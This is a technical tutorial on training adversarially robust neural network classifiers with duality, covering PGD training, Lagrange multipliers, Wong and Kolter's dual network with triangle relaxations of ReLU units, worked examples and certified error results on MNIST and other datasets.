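# Training adversarially robust neural networks with duality

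## The robust training problem and what duality offers

Adversarially robust training fits a classifier so that its answers stay correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the inputs. The need for it became clear around 2013 and 2014, when researchers found that neural networks with excellent test results often change their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Much simpler models have the same weakness. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fitted a logistic regression, which computes a single weighted sum of the pixels, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, each in its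 most damaging direction, the error rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered that much.

Training against such alterations means solving one optimisation problem inside another, because the training objective uses each example's loss under its worst alteration. Finding that alteration exactly is intractable for deep networks. Duality, a set of results from optimisation theory, pairs a hard minimisation with a second problem in which every candidate answer, even a poor one, gives a valid bound on the first. Several families of training algorithms are based on duality.

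### The adversary and the objective

The adversary may add a perturbation δ to an input x as long as the size of δ, measured by a norm, is at most ε. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) list the usual norms in *Adversarial Examples*, and two matter most here. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ adversary may change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. Both norms define exactly which perturbations are allowed, although neither is a good model of what people notice, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

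Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the training goal in the form that most later work uses. With weights θ, loss L and correct label y, it is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. Because it is nested inside the minimum, the adversary chooses δ after the weights are fixed and can tailor it to them.

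Margins make the inner problem easier to handle. For each rival class j, let mⱼ be the true class's score minus the score of j. The network classifies the whole ball around x correctly exactly when the smallest value of every mⱼ over that ball is positive. The cross-entropy loss, the usual one for classification, depends on the scores only through these margins:

L = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)).

It falls as any margin rises. A guaranteed lower bound on each margin therefore gives a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss.

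### Adversarial training with PGD

Standard adversarial training approximates the inner maximum using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps to increase the loss and projects back onto the ball whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the loop is as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples and pick a random starting δ inside the ball for each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
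3. Move every coordinate of δ by a fixed step η in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip it: δ ← clip(δ + η·sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε). Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
4. Hold δ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x + δ.
5. Average over the batch, take an ordinary descent step on the weights and start again.

A single step of size ε from x itself is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced.

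Step 4 ignores how the best δ changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the gradient of the maximum over δ equals the ordinary gradient at the maximising δ. The theorem requires a true maximiser and a smooth loss, but PGD finds only an approximate maximiser, and the loss of a ReLU network (one whose hidden units output max(0, input)) is not smooth. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry, reports that in practice the method works better the closer the search comes to the maximum.

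Adversarial training does reduce the attack error. The tutorial's small convolutional network for MNIST, after ordinary training, had a clean error of 1.1% and an attack error of 71% under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.1. After adversarial training, the attack error was 2.8%. Mądry and colleagues used a larger radius, ε = 0.3, and trained with 40 steps of size 0.01. Their network had an attack error of 6.8% against the same attack, and 10.7% against one with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps and ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The clean error was 12.7%. At the same radius, the network's attack error rose with the effort spent on the search, from 43.9% for FGSM to 50.0% for 7 steps of PGD and 54.2% for 20.

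### Bounds from below and from above

Any δ that a search finds is one the adversary could use, so the loss there cannot exceed the worst case. A dual bound lies on the other side:

loss at the δ that PGD finds ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the dual bound.

A one-dimensional example shows how far the left-hand side can fall short. Suppose the input is x = 0, with ε = 0.2 and a margin of 1 − 30·max(0, x − 0.15). The margin is flat around zero, so PGD started at the input has a zero gradient and reports a margin of 1. But at x = 0.2 the margin is −0.5, which is a misclassification. A random start lands on the sloping part one time in eight, so twenty random restarts all miss it about 7% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixels, the misclassified region can take up a far smaller share of the ball.

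Training makes this worse, because the optimiser can change the weights until the search fails. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that a lower bound is misleadingly small where it is loose, so minimising the bound tends to lead to such places. FGSM training is the clearest case. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error of an MNIST network on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples at a large radius fit those particular examples and have no robustness to PGD.

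The empirical evidence is fairly reassuring that training against PGD itself does not suffer in the same way. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. A low PGD loss is therefore good evidence of robustness but not proof, because, as they concede, the experiment does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

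Minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss has the opposite effect, steering the optimiser away from weights at which the bound is loose, because the bound overstates their loss. When the lower bound on every margin is positive, no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction, including any found by future attacks. The proof covers one example, one norm and one radius, so the bound must be computed again for each new input. The proof can also fail on inputs that are safe, so the certified error may be well above the true worst-case error. Keeping the bound tight restricts the weights, which can reduce accuracy. Kolter and Mądry judge in their tutorial that PGD training gives better clean error, and better error under the best known attacks, than training on convex upper bounds.

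Computing the inner maximum exactly would avoid the choice, but according to Raghunathan and colleagues, exact methods in 2018 could take several hours on a single example for a network with a few hundred hidden units. Training would require this computation at every step.

### Multipliers, conjugates and dual norms

Suppose the task is to minimise f(δ) subject to a constraint c(δ) ≤ 0. Here f would be a margin and c(δ) = ‖δ‖ − ε. Instead of enforcing the constraint, attach a price μ ≥ 0 to breaking it, and minimise freely:

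g(μ) = min over all δ of [ f(δ) + μ·c(δ) ].

The variable μ is a Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable, and g is the dual function. For any δ that obeys the constraint, μ·c(δ) is zero or negative, so f(δ) is at least f(δ) + μ·c(δ), which is at least g(μ). Hence g(μ) never exceeds the true minimum. This result is called weak duality, and it holds even when f is not convex. Boyd and Vandenberghe add in *Convex Optimization* that finding the μ that gives the largest lower bound is always a convex problem, even when the original problem is not.

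Strong duality means that the dual bound at the best multiplier μ equals the minimum. It usually holds for convex problems. Slater's condition, which is sufficient for these problems, requires a point that satisfies the constraints with strict inequality. For a norm ball of positive radius, δ = 0 is such a point. The best μ is also the rate at which the minimum falls as the constraint loosens.

Two further tools save work in computing g. The conjugate of a function f is

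f*(u) = max over δ of [ u·δ − f(δ) ],

the most by which a linear function with slope u can rise above f. The minimisation inside g often has exactly this shape, up to a sign, so a known conjugate gives the dual at once.

The dual norm answers a narrower question, namely how much a linear function can gain over a ball of radius one:

‖u‖* = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of u·δ.

In the unit ℓ∞ ball, each coordinate of δ can move by a full unit in whichever direction increases uᵀδ, so the gain is the sum of the absolute values of u's entries, which is the ℓ1 norm. In the unit ℓ2 ball, the best δ points along u, and the gain is the ℓ2 norm of u. So ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is dual to itself. The conjugate of a norm is therefore 0 when ‖u‖* ≤ 1 and infinite otherwise.

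### The linear case, where duality is exact

Let the margin be w·x, where w is the difference between the true class's weight vector and the rival's. A perturbation changes it by w·δ. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, derives the largest possible change in a few lines: x plays no part in the optimisation, rescaling δ pulls ε out in front, and what remains is the definition of the dual norm. The worst margin is therefore

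w·x − ε‖w‖*.

Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.2. The unperturbed margin is 2 − 1 = 1.

| Adversary's norm | Dual norm of w | Worst δ | Worst margin | Radius at which the margin reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 = 3 | (−0.2, 0.2) | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| ℓ2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (−0.18, 0.09) | 1 − 0.45 ≈ 0.55 | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |

The last column shows the margin divided by the dual norm, the formula Zhao gives for the distance from a point to a linear decision boundary.

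Using a multiplier gives the same result. For the ℓ∞ adversary, g(μ) is the minimum over δ of 1 + w·δ + μ(‖δ‖∞ − 0.2). If μ is below 3, the adversary can enlarge δ so that w·δ falls faster than the penalty μ‖δ‖∞ grows, and g(μ) is minus infinity. If μ is at least 3, the best δ is zero and g(μ) = 1 − 0.2μ. Setting μ = 4 gives a bound of 0.2, which is valid but loose. Setting μ = 3 gives 0.4, the true worst margin. This value of μ is also the amount of margin the classifier loses per unit of radius.

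High dimension makes this loss dangerous. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the weights average 0.05 in absolute value, an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1 can move the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 ≈ 3.9 without changing any pixel by more than a tenth of its range.

Robust training of a linear classifier now needs no search at all. With labels y = ±1 and a bias b, substituting the worst margin into the logistic loss turns the min-max problem into a plain minimisation of the average of

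log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this ℓ1 penalty and stressed that it is subtracted from the margin inside the loss, not added to the loss. In the example above, it raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.513, an increase of 0.2. For an input with a margin of 9, the same 0.6 drop in margin adds only about 0.0001. Ordinary ℓ1 weight decay with the same coefficient would add 0.6 in both cases, because it penalises large weights even when the margin is already large. They successfully trained deeper MNIST networks on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025.

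With more than two classes, the formula gives a slightly inexact worst-case loss even for linear models. It is exact for each rival class separately, which is enough to decide whether any perturbation causes an error. But the cross-entropy loss combines the margins against all rival classes, and a single δ usually cannot be the worst for all of them at once. Putting every worst-case margin into the loss therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss rather than its exact value.

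### What nonlinear layers change

Wong and Kolter (2018) note in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that the set of outputs the adversary can reach is no longer convex in a network with hidden layers. Strong duality generally fails there, but weak duality still holds. If only the radius constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, computing g means minimising over δ through the whole network, which may be as hard as the original problem. The usual remedy is to treat the input of each hidden unit as a separate variable, tie it to the layer below with an equality constraint, and give that constraint a multiplier too. The minimisation then splits into small, easy problems.

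The splitting has a cost, which a network with two hidden units is enough to show. Let the input be x = 0 with ε = 0.2, let both units compute max(0, x), and let the margin be 0.05 plus the first unit minus the second. The units always cancel, so the margin is 0.05 everywhere and the input is safe. Now give the units separate inputs a₁ and a₂, each between −0.2 and 0.2, with prices on the constraints that both equal x. The best prices turn out to be ½ and −½, which leaves three pieces:

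- the constant, 0.05;
- the minimum over a₁ of max(0, a₁) − a₁/2, which is 0, at a₁ = 0;
- the minimum over a₂ of −max(0, a₂) + a₂/2, which is −0.1, at a₂ = 0.2 or −0.2.

The bound is −0.05, and no other choice of Lagrange multipliers improves it, so the dual bound fails to certify a safe input. The two minimisations give different values for the same variable, and the multipliers, which enter linearly, cannot make those values equal.

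But the gap depends on the weights, which training can change. If the two units feed the output with weights 0.4 and −0.4 instead of 1 and −1, the network computes the same function, but the last piece shrinks to −0.04 and the bound becomes 0.01, so the input is now certified. This is why it can help to train on a dual bound instead of only computing one for a finished network. Gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten the bound as well as to make the predictions correct.

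Bounding the inner maximum in this way is the most direct use of duality in robust training. Wong and Kolter relax the ReLU units so that the problem becomes a linear programme, then use the fact that any feasible dual solution gives a guarantee. Sinha and colleagues leave the network unrelaxed and replace the fixed radius with a penalty, weighted by γ, on how far the adversary moves the data. Wong and Kolter observe that the resulting guarantee, which concerns a distance between whole distributions of data, is hard to translate into one for a fixed radius around each input. A third approach replaces the maximum with an expectation over perturbations sampled from a distribution that favours high losses. Robey and colleagues develop it in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, where they argue that the search for worst-case perturbations is non-convex and hard to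 optimise.

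## A linear programme whose dual is a network

A linear programme minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and its dual is another linear programme. Wong and Kolter's relaxation turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear programme, and they get a lower bound from the dual without solving either programme. The calculation closely resembles backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training, so standard deep learning software can run it.

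### The triangle around an unstable unit

Number the layers from 1 to K. Let aᵢ be the inputs to the units of layer i and hᵢ their outputs, and let h₀ = x + δ be the perturbed input. The network computes

aᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ in every layer, and hᵢ = max(0, aᵢ) in every layer but the last.

The class scores are a_K. The margin against a rival class is c·a_K, where c has 1 in the true class's position, −1 in the rival's and 0 elsewhere. The adversary minimises this margin over the ball, and every part of this problem is linear except the ReLU equations.

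Suppose that limits ℓ ≤ a ≤ u are available for the input of each hidden unit. If ℓ is at least 0, the unit copies its input, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Both are linear rules, so stable units cause no trouble. For an unstable unit, with ℓ < 0 < u, the possible pairs (a, h) form a bent line from (ℓ, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing that line is the triangle with those three corners:

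h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used these three inequalities to speed up an exact verifier. The verifier searches over combinations of active and inactive units and discards those that the linear approximation rules out. The triangle is tallest at the bend, a = 0, where its upper edge is −uℓ/(u − ℓ) above the true output. For example, a unit with limits −1 and 1 can have a relaxed output of 0.5 when its true output is 0.

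Replacing the unstable ReLUs with triangles makes finding the smallest margin a linear programme. The relaxed problem allows every output the real network can produce, and more, so its minimum is never above the network's true smallest margin, and a positive minimum certifies the input.

Locus Lab (2019), the research group behind the method, illustrates this on twelve points in the plane. An ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units classified all twelve correctly, and an off-the-shelf solver certified eight of them. For three of the others, the decision boundary crossed the square of allowed perturbations. A plot of the boundary showed that the remaining point was safe, but it could not be certified because its relaxed minimum was negative. The group adds that the relaxation is far too loose to be useful on typical networks trained on real data. It is also slow, because each example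 needs a linear programme for every rival class.

### Pricing the layers

Taking the dual removes the need for a solver. Attach a vector of multipliers νᵢ to the equation that defines aᵢ, and add it to the margin:

c·a_K + Σᵢ νᵢ·(aᵢ − Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ).

The constraints linking the layers are equations, so their multipliers ν can have either sign. We then minimise over all the a's and h's as if the layers were unconnected, keeping only the ball around x and the triangles. By weak duality, the result is a lower bound for any ν. To split the minimisation into separate parts, we define ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀνᵢ₊₁, the total weight on the output hᵢ.

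The scores a_K appear only in (c + ν_K)·a_K. Because a_K is unconstrained, the minimum of this term is minus infinity unless ν_K = −c, which fixes the multipliers of the last layer. The perturbed input appears only in −ν̂₀·(x + δ), whose minimum over the ball is −ν̂₀·x − ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ by the definition of the dual norm. The biases contribute a constant.

What remains is one small problem for each hidden unit: minimise ν·a − ν̂·h over its permitted pairs (a, h). On a triangle, a linear function takes its minimum at a corner, and the three corners give the values

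- νℓ at (ℓ, 0),
- 0 at (0, 0),
- u(ν − ν̂) at (u, u).

If ν̂ is positive, a higher output lowers the margin, so the adversary wants the unit's output to be as large as possible. Setting ν = ν̂·u/(u − ℓ) makes the values at the two outer corners equal, at ℓν, which is negative. Raising ν would lower the value at one of these corners and reducing it would lower the value at the other, so this choice is best for the unit alone. If ν̂ is negative, the adversary wants the output to be as small as possible. Any ν between ν̂ and 0 then keeps the values at all three corners at zero or above, so the unit does not lower the bound. These choices have the form ν = αν̂, with α between 0 and 1.

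| Hidden unit | Value of ν | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always inactive (u ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always active (ℓ ≥ 0) | ν̂ | 0 |
| Unstable, ν̂ > 0 | ν̂·u/(u − ℓ) | ℓν, a negative number |
| Unstable, ν̂ < 0 | αν̂, with α free in [0, 1] | 0 |

These rules define the dual network. It starts with −c at the output, multiplies by the transposed weights to get ν̂, scales each entry by the slope in the table to get ν, and repeats these steps down to the input. Backpropagation also multiplies by the transposed weights, but it scales by 1 where a unit is active at x and by 0 where it is not. The dual network keeps those slopes for stable units and uses intermediate ones for unstable units. Wong and Kolter prove that every feasible point of the dual programme arises in this way, with the α's as the only free variables.

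### The four terms of the bound

Adding the pieces gives the dual objective:

J = −Σᵢ νᵢ·bᵢ − ν̂₀·x − ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ + Σ ℓ·max(0, ν),

where the last sum runs over the unstable units. The first term carries the biases through the dual network, and the second is the contribution of the unperturbed input. The third is what the adversary gains by moving that input. The fourth is the charge for relaxing the ReLUs: each unstable unit with ν̂ > 0 costs the height of its triangle times ν̂.

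A simpler way to understand J is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that has the slope listed in the table. For a unit the adversary wants active, the line is the upper edge of the triangle, and for one the adversary wants quiet, it is a line of slope α through the origin, which never rises above the ReLU between ℓ and u. The network then becomes a linear function of the input, with gradient −ν̂₀, that lies on or below the margin everywhere in the ball. J is the exact minimum of this function over the ball, given by the same formula as the robust margin of a linear classifier.

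Strong duality holds for this linear programme, so the best α's give its minimum exactly. Finding them means solving an optimisation problem for each example and each rival class, so Wong and Kolter instead set α = u/(u − ℓ), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge. The bound is valid for any α in [0, 1], though this choice may make it looser. The choice also makes the slope independent of the sign of ν̂, so the dual network is a linear map when the limits are held fixed, which considerably affects how much computation it needs.

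### Two hidden units, worked through

In this example, the input is x = (0.6, 0.2) and the ℓ∞ radius is ε = 0.5. The two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the margin is the first unit's output minus the second's, plus 0.85. Without perturbation, the margin is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.85 = 1.25.

The inputs to the two units are 0.8 and 0.4. Each depends on both coordinates with weight 1 or −1, so the adversary can shift either input by up to 2 × 0.5 = 1. The limits are therefore [−0.2, 1.8] for the first unit and [−0.6, 1.4] for the second, and both units are unstable. The slopes of their upper edges are 1.8/2 = 0.9 and 1.4/2 = 0.7.

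The backward pass starts from −1 at the margin. The output weights are 1 and −1, so ν̂₁ = (−1, 1). The first entry is negative, so the first unit gets a free slope α and ν = −α. The second is positive, so ν = 0.7. Multiplying by the transposed weights of the first layer gives

ν̂₀ = (0.7 − α, −0.7 − α).

The table shows the four terms of J for several values of α.

| Term | α = 0 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
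|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Unperturbed input | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Adversary's move | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Relaxation charge | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Lower bound on the margin | −0.55 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Wong and Kolter's fixed slope is 0.9 here and gives a bound of −0.03, which is too low to certify the input. The best slope, 0.7, gives a bound of 0.01, which certifies it. Only slopes between 0.6875 and 0.75 give a positive bound. Interval arithmetic combines the first unit's lowest output, 0, with the second unit's highest, 1.4, even though no single input produces both. Its bound is 0 − 1.4 + 0.85 = −0.55, the same as the dual bound with α = 0.

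The true minimum is 0.25. At the input (0.3, −0.3), for example, the first unit outputs 0 and the second 0.6. So the original input is comfortably robust, but of the three bounds (intervals, fixed slopes and optimised slopes), only the one with optimised slopes certifies it.

Setting α = 0.7 works best because the second unit's line also has slope 0.7. The two lines' dependence on x₁ then cancels, so the adversary gains nothing by changing x₁. At α = 0.9 the terms no longer cancel, and lowering x₁ by 0.5 reduces the linear function by another 0.1.

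The line that fits the first unit's ReLU most closely gives the worst of the three bounds, so examining that unit alone would not reveal which slope is best. That line has slope 1, and the area between it and the ReLU is only 0.02, compared with 0.18 for slope 0.9 and 0.50 for slope 0.7. The same problem affects other activation functions. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that linear relaxations that are optimal for each unit may not give the tightest bound on the output.

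### Limits for the deeper layers

All of this assumes that the limits ℓ and u are known. They are easy to compute exactly in the first hidden layer. Each unit's input there is a linear function of x, so its limits are its unperturbed value plus and minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of its row of weights.

In deeper layers the dual bound itself supplies the limits. Finding the smallest input to a unit in layer i is the same kind of problem as finding the smallest margin, on a network that stops at layer i. Only the objective changes: c becomes a vector with 1 in that unit's position and 0 elsewhere. Using −1 in place of 1 bounds the largest input. The bound for layer i needs limits for the layers below it and for no others, so the calculation proceeds upwards:

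1. Compute the limits of the first hidden layer directly.
2. Use them to set the slopes of that layer's units.
3. Run the dual network from each unit of the next layer down to the input, and take J for both signs of the objective as that unit's limits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every hidden layer has limits, then run the dual network once more from the margins.

Locus Lab points out that caching intermediate results avoids restarting the computation at every layer. With fixed slopes, a unit's lower and upper bounds also share most of their computation, because negating the objective only changes the sign of every ν. The bias and input terms then change sign, the ℓ1 norm stays the same, and only the relaxation term has to be recomputed.

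In the example, suppose the network had another layer, and the margin computed above were the input to one of that layer's ReLUs. The lower limit would still be −0.03. For the upper limit, reversing the signs moves the relaxation term to the first unit, where it equals 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the limit is 0.85 + 0.44 + 0.90 + 0.18 = 2.37. Interval arithmetic would give [−0.55, 2.65], and the true range is [0.25, 2.25].

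The true range is entirely positive, so this unit is in fact stable. It counts as unstable under both sets of limits, but the triangle is only 0.03 high with the dual limits, compared with 0.46 with the interval limits. Errors in the limits compound with depth, because looser limits make a larger triangle, which loosens the limits of the next layer.

Ehlers addressed the same problem with more computation. The verifier starts from interval arithmetic, then solves two linear programmes for every unit, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. The tighter limits give smaller triangles, and the process can be repeated with them. This is practical for checking a trained network of modest size. During training, the limits change with every weight update, and Wong and Kolter's backward pass computes them without a solver.

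### Where the bound loses tightness

In the two-unit example, the bound with fixed slopes is 0.28 below the true minimum. Suboptimal dual variables account for 0.04 of this gap, the difference between −0.03 and 0.01, and a better choice of α removes it. The other 0.24 comes from the triangle relaxation, and no choice of dual variables can remove it, because 0.01 is the exact minimum of the linear programme.

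That minimum occurs at (0.3, −0.3), where the true margin is also lowest. The first unit outputs 0 there, in both the real network and the relaxed one. The second unit has an input of 0.6 and should output 0.6, but its triangle allows 0.84. That value makes sense only as an average of the unit's outputs at two corners of the ball, (1.1, −0.3) with weight 0.6 and (0.1, 0.7) with weight 0.4. At both corners the first unit outputs 0.8, not 0. Because each triangle involves only one unit, the relaxation can combine the second unit's average over these corners with the first unit's output at (0.3, −0.3). Treating both units together would give the exact answer in this case.

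Taking the dual of the original, non-convex problem, without first relaxing the ReLUs to triangles, does not improve the bound. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this direct dual gives the same bound as the best relaxation that treats each activation separately, which for ReLUs is the triangle relaxation. In the earlier example of two units that always cancel, both give a bound of −0.05.

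More elaborate relaxations do not remove the difficulty. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) cite a proof that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. They find that relaxations that treat all the units of a layer jointly are inexact too. In one of their examples, the first hidden layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never the midpoint (1, 1). The layers above it compute |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|, where h₁ and h₂ are the two outputs. This is 0 at the midpoint and at least 1 at every point the layer can produce. A convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), so the lower bound cannot exceed 0. Other weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues also prove that splitting the input region into enough convex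 pieces, or rewriting the network with extra ReLUs, can make joint relaxations exact, though solving them takes far more computation than solving the triangle version.

How much each source of looseness matters depends on the network. Salman and colleagues measured both on MNIST. They solved the linear programmes to optimality, including those for every unit's limits, and compared the results with those from Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes and from an exact solver. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The true worst-case error is known only to within a range where the exact solver reached its one-hour time limit on some examples.

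| Training | ε | True worst-case error | Certified error, programmes solved | Certified error, fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| On the dual bound | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

For the first two networks, better dual variables and limits reduce the certified error by about ten points, but the triangle relaxation alone still keeps it at least 17 points above the true error after ordinary training and at least 27 points above after PGD training. Optimising the slopes would not make the bound useful for such networks. For the networks trained on the bound, the relaxation adds less than three points to the certified error at ε = 0.1 and almost nothing at ε = 0.3, where most of the remaining gap comes from the fixed slopes and the looser limits.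 The triangle relaxation therefore loosens the bound much less when training has adapted the weights to it.

### Why the exact computation is quadratic

Once all the limits are known, bounding the margins takes little computation. A ten-class problem needs nine backward passes, one for each rival class. Most of the computation goes into finding the limits, because every hidden unit above the first layer needs its own value of J.

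Two of the four terms, the bias and input terms, are linear in ν, so with fixed slopes, one forward pass of x and one for each layer's biases give both terms for every unit at once. The ℓ1 norm and the relaxation term cannot be computed this way because they involve absolute values and positive parts, which depend on the individual entries of ν̂₀ and ν. For instance, (0, 0) and (5, −5) both sum to zero, but their ℓ1 norms are 0 and 10.

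The entries therefore have to be computed one by one. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) describes the exact method, which sends one vector through the dual network for each input dimension, to get ν̂₀, and one for each unstable unit, to get that unit's ν. Each vector shows how strongly its input coordinate or unit affects every unit further up. The paper's small MNIST network has 784 inputs and 4,804 hidden units. If every unit were unstable, computing the limits for a single image would take 5,588 passes, compared with one forward and one backward pass in ordinary training.

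Both the number of passes and the work in each pass grow with the size of the network, so the total work is quadratic in the number of hidden units in the worst case. If most units are stable, the number of passes falls towards the number of input dimensions, which is still 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Training also takes a lot of memory, because the gradient of the bound with respect to the weights depends on all these intermediate vectors. Wong and colleagues avoid the quadratic growth during training by estimating the two sums from a fixed number of random projections. They compute the exact bound only at test time, when there are no gradients to store.

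## Training on the dual network and scaling it up

The dual network gives a lower bound on the margin against each rival class. Training needs a single number to minimise, so the bounds have to enter a loss function. Wong and Kolter prove that they can take the place of the class scores, provided that the loss meets two conditions:

- adding the same constant to every class score leaves the loss unchanged;
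- raising a rival's score never lowers the loss.

Cross-entropy meets both. So do the hinge loss and the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a misclassification and 0 otherwise.

### The robust loss

Let J now stand for the whole list of dual bounds. Its entry Jⱼ is the bound on the margin against class j, and the true class's entry is 0. The theorem is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(a_K, y) ≤ L(−J, y),

where a_K is the vector of class scores at x + δ. Wong and Kolter call the right-hand side the robust loss.

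The proof has three steps. First, subtracting the true class's score from every score leaves the loss unchanged and turns each rival's score into minus its margin. Second, replacing each negated margin with its highest value over the ball cannot lower the loss. Third, replacing that value with −Jⱼ, which is at least as high, cannot lower the loss either. As with linear classifiers, the second step loosens the bound because a single δ is rarely the worst for every rival at once. The third step adds any looseness in the dual bound.

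For example, suppose there are three classes, the margins at x are 1.25 and 2, and the dual bounds on them are −0.03 and 0.8. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−1.25 + e^−2) ≈ 0.35, and the robust loss is log(1 + e^0.03 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.91. The true worst-case loss lies between the two. With the zero-one loss, the robust loss is 1 whenever one of the bounds is negative, so its average over a test set is the certified error.

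### The training loop

Training then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples and look up the current radius ε.
2. For each example, compute the limits of the hidden units layer by layer, then run the dual network from the margins to get J.
3. Put −J into the cross-entropy loss where the class scores would normally go.
4. Differentiate the result with respect to the weights.
5. Average over the batch, take an ordinary descent step, and raise ε if the schedule calls for it.

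Unlike PGD training, training on the dual bound does not need Danskin's theorem to justify its gradient step, because J is an explicit formula. The gradient in step 4 also includes the weights' effect on the limits ℓ and u, so a descent step can lower the loss by making an unstable unit stable.

Training can get stuck if it starts at the full radius, as some of Wong and Kolter's MNIST runs did at ε = 0.1, depending on the random initial weights. With the same seeds, those runs all converged when ε started at 0.05 and rose in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The runs probably got stuck because the bound is too loose to be informative for an untrained network at a large radius. In small random networks, Wong and Kolter found the relaxation very close to the true set of outputs at ε = 0.05 and much looser at 0.25, because a larger radius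 makes more units unstable.

After training, the certificate for an input x can be checked without knowing its true label. If the lower bounds on the predicted class's margins are all positive, the network gives every input within ε of x the same prediction, so x cannot be an adversarial example made by changing a correctly classified input by at most ε. All such adversarial examples therefore fail this test, but so do some harmless inputs. Wong and Kolter also use five or six steps of Newton's method to find the largest radius at which each input still passes. For correctly classified MNIST images, this radius was around 0.007 after ordinary training and 0.1 after training at ε = 0.1.

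### The first results

Wong and Kolter trained image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format) and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). Each classifier had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 channels, and a fully connected layer of 100 units. They also trained a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units on HAR, a dataset for recognising a person's activity from smartphone sensor readings.

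| Data set | ε | Training | Clean error | Attack error (PGD) | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | On the dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | On the dual bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
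| HAR | 0.05 | On the dual bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | On the dual bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The last row is not entirely reliable because the paper's text gives different results for the same experiment, with 42.09% certified error and 34.52% attack error. Wong's doctoral thesis, *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* (2020), repeats both versions.

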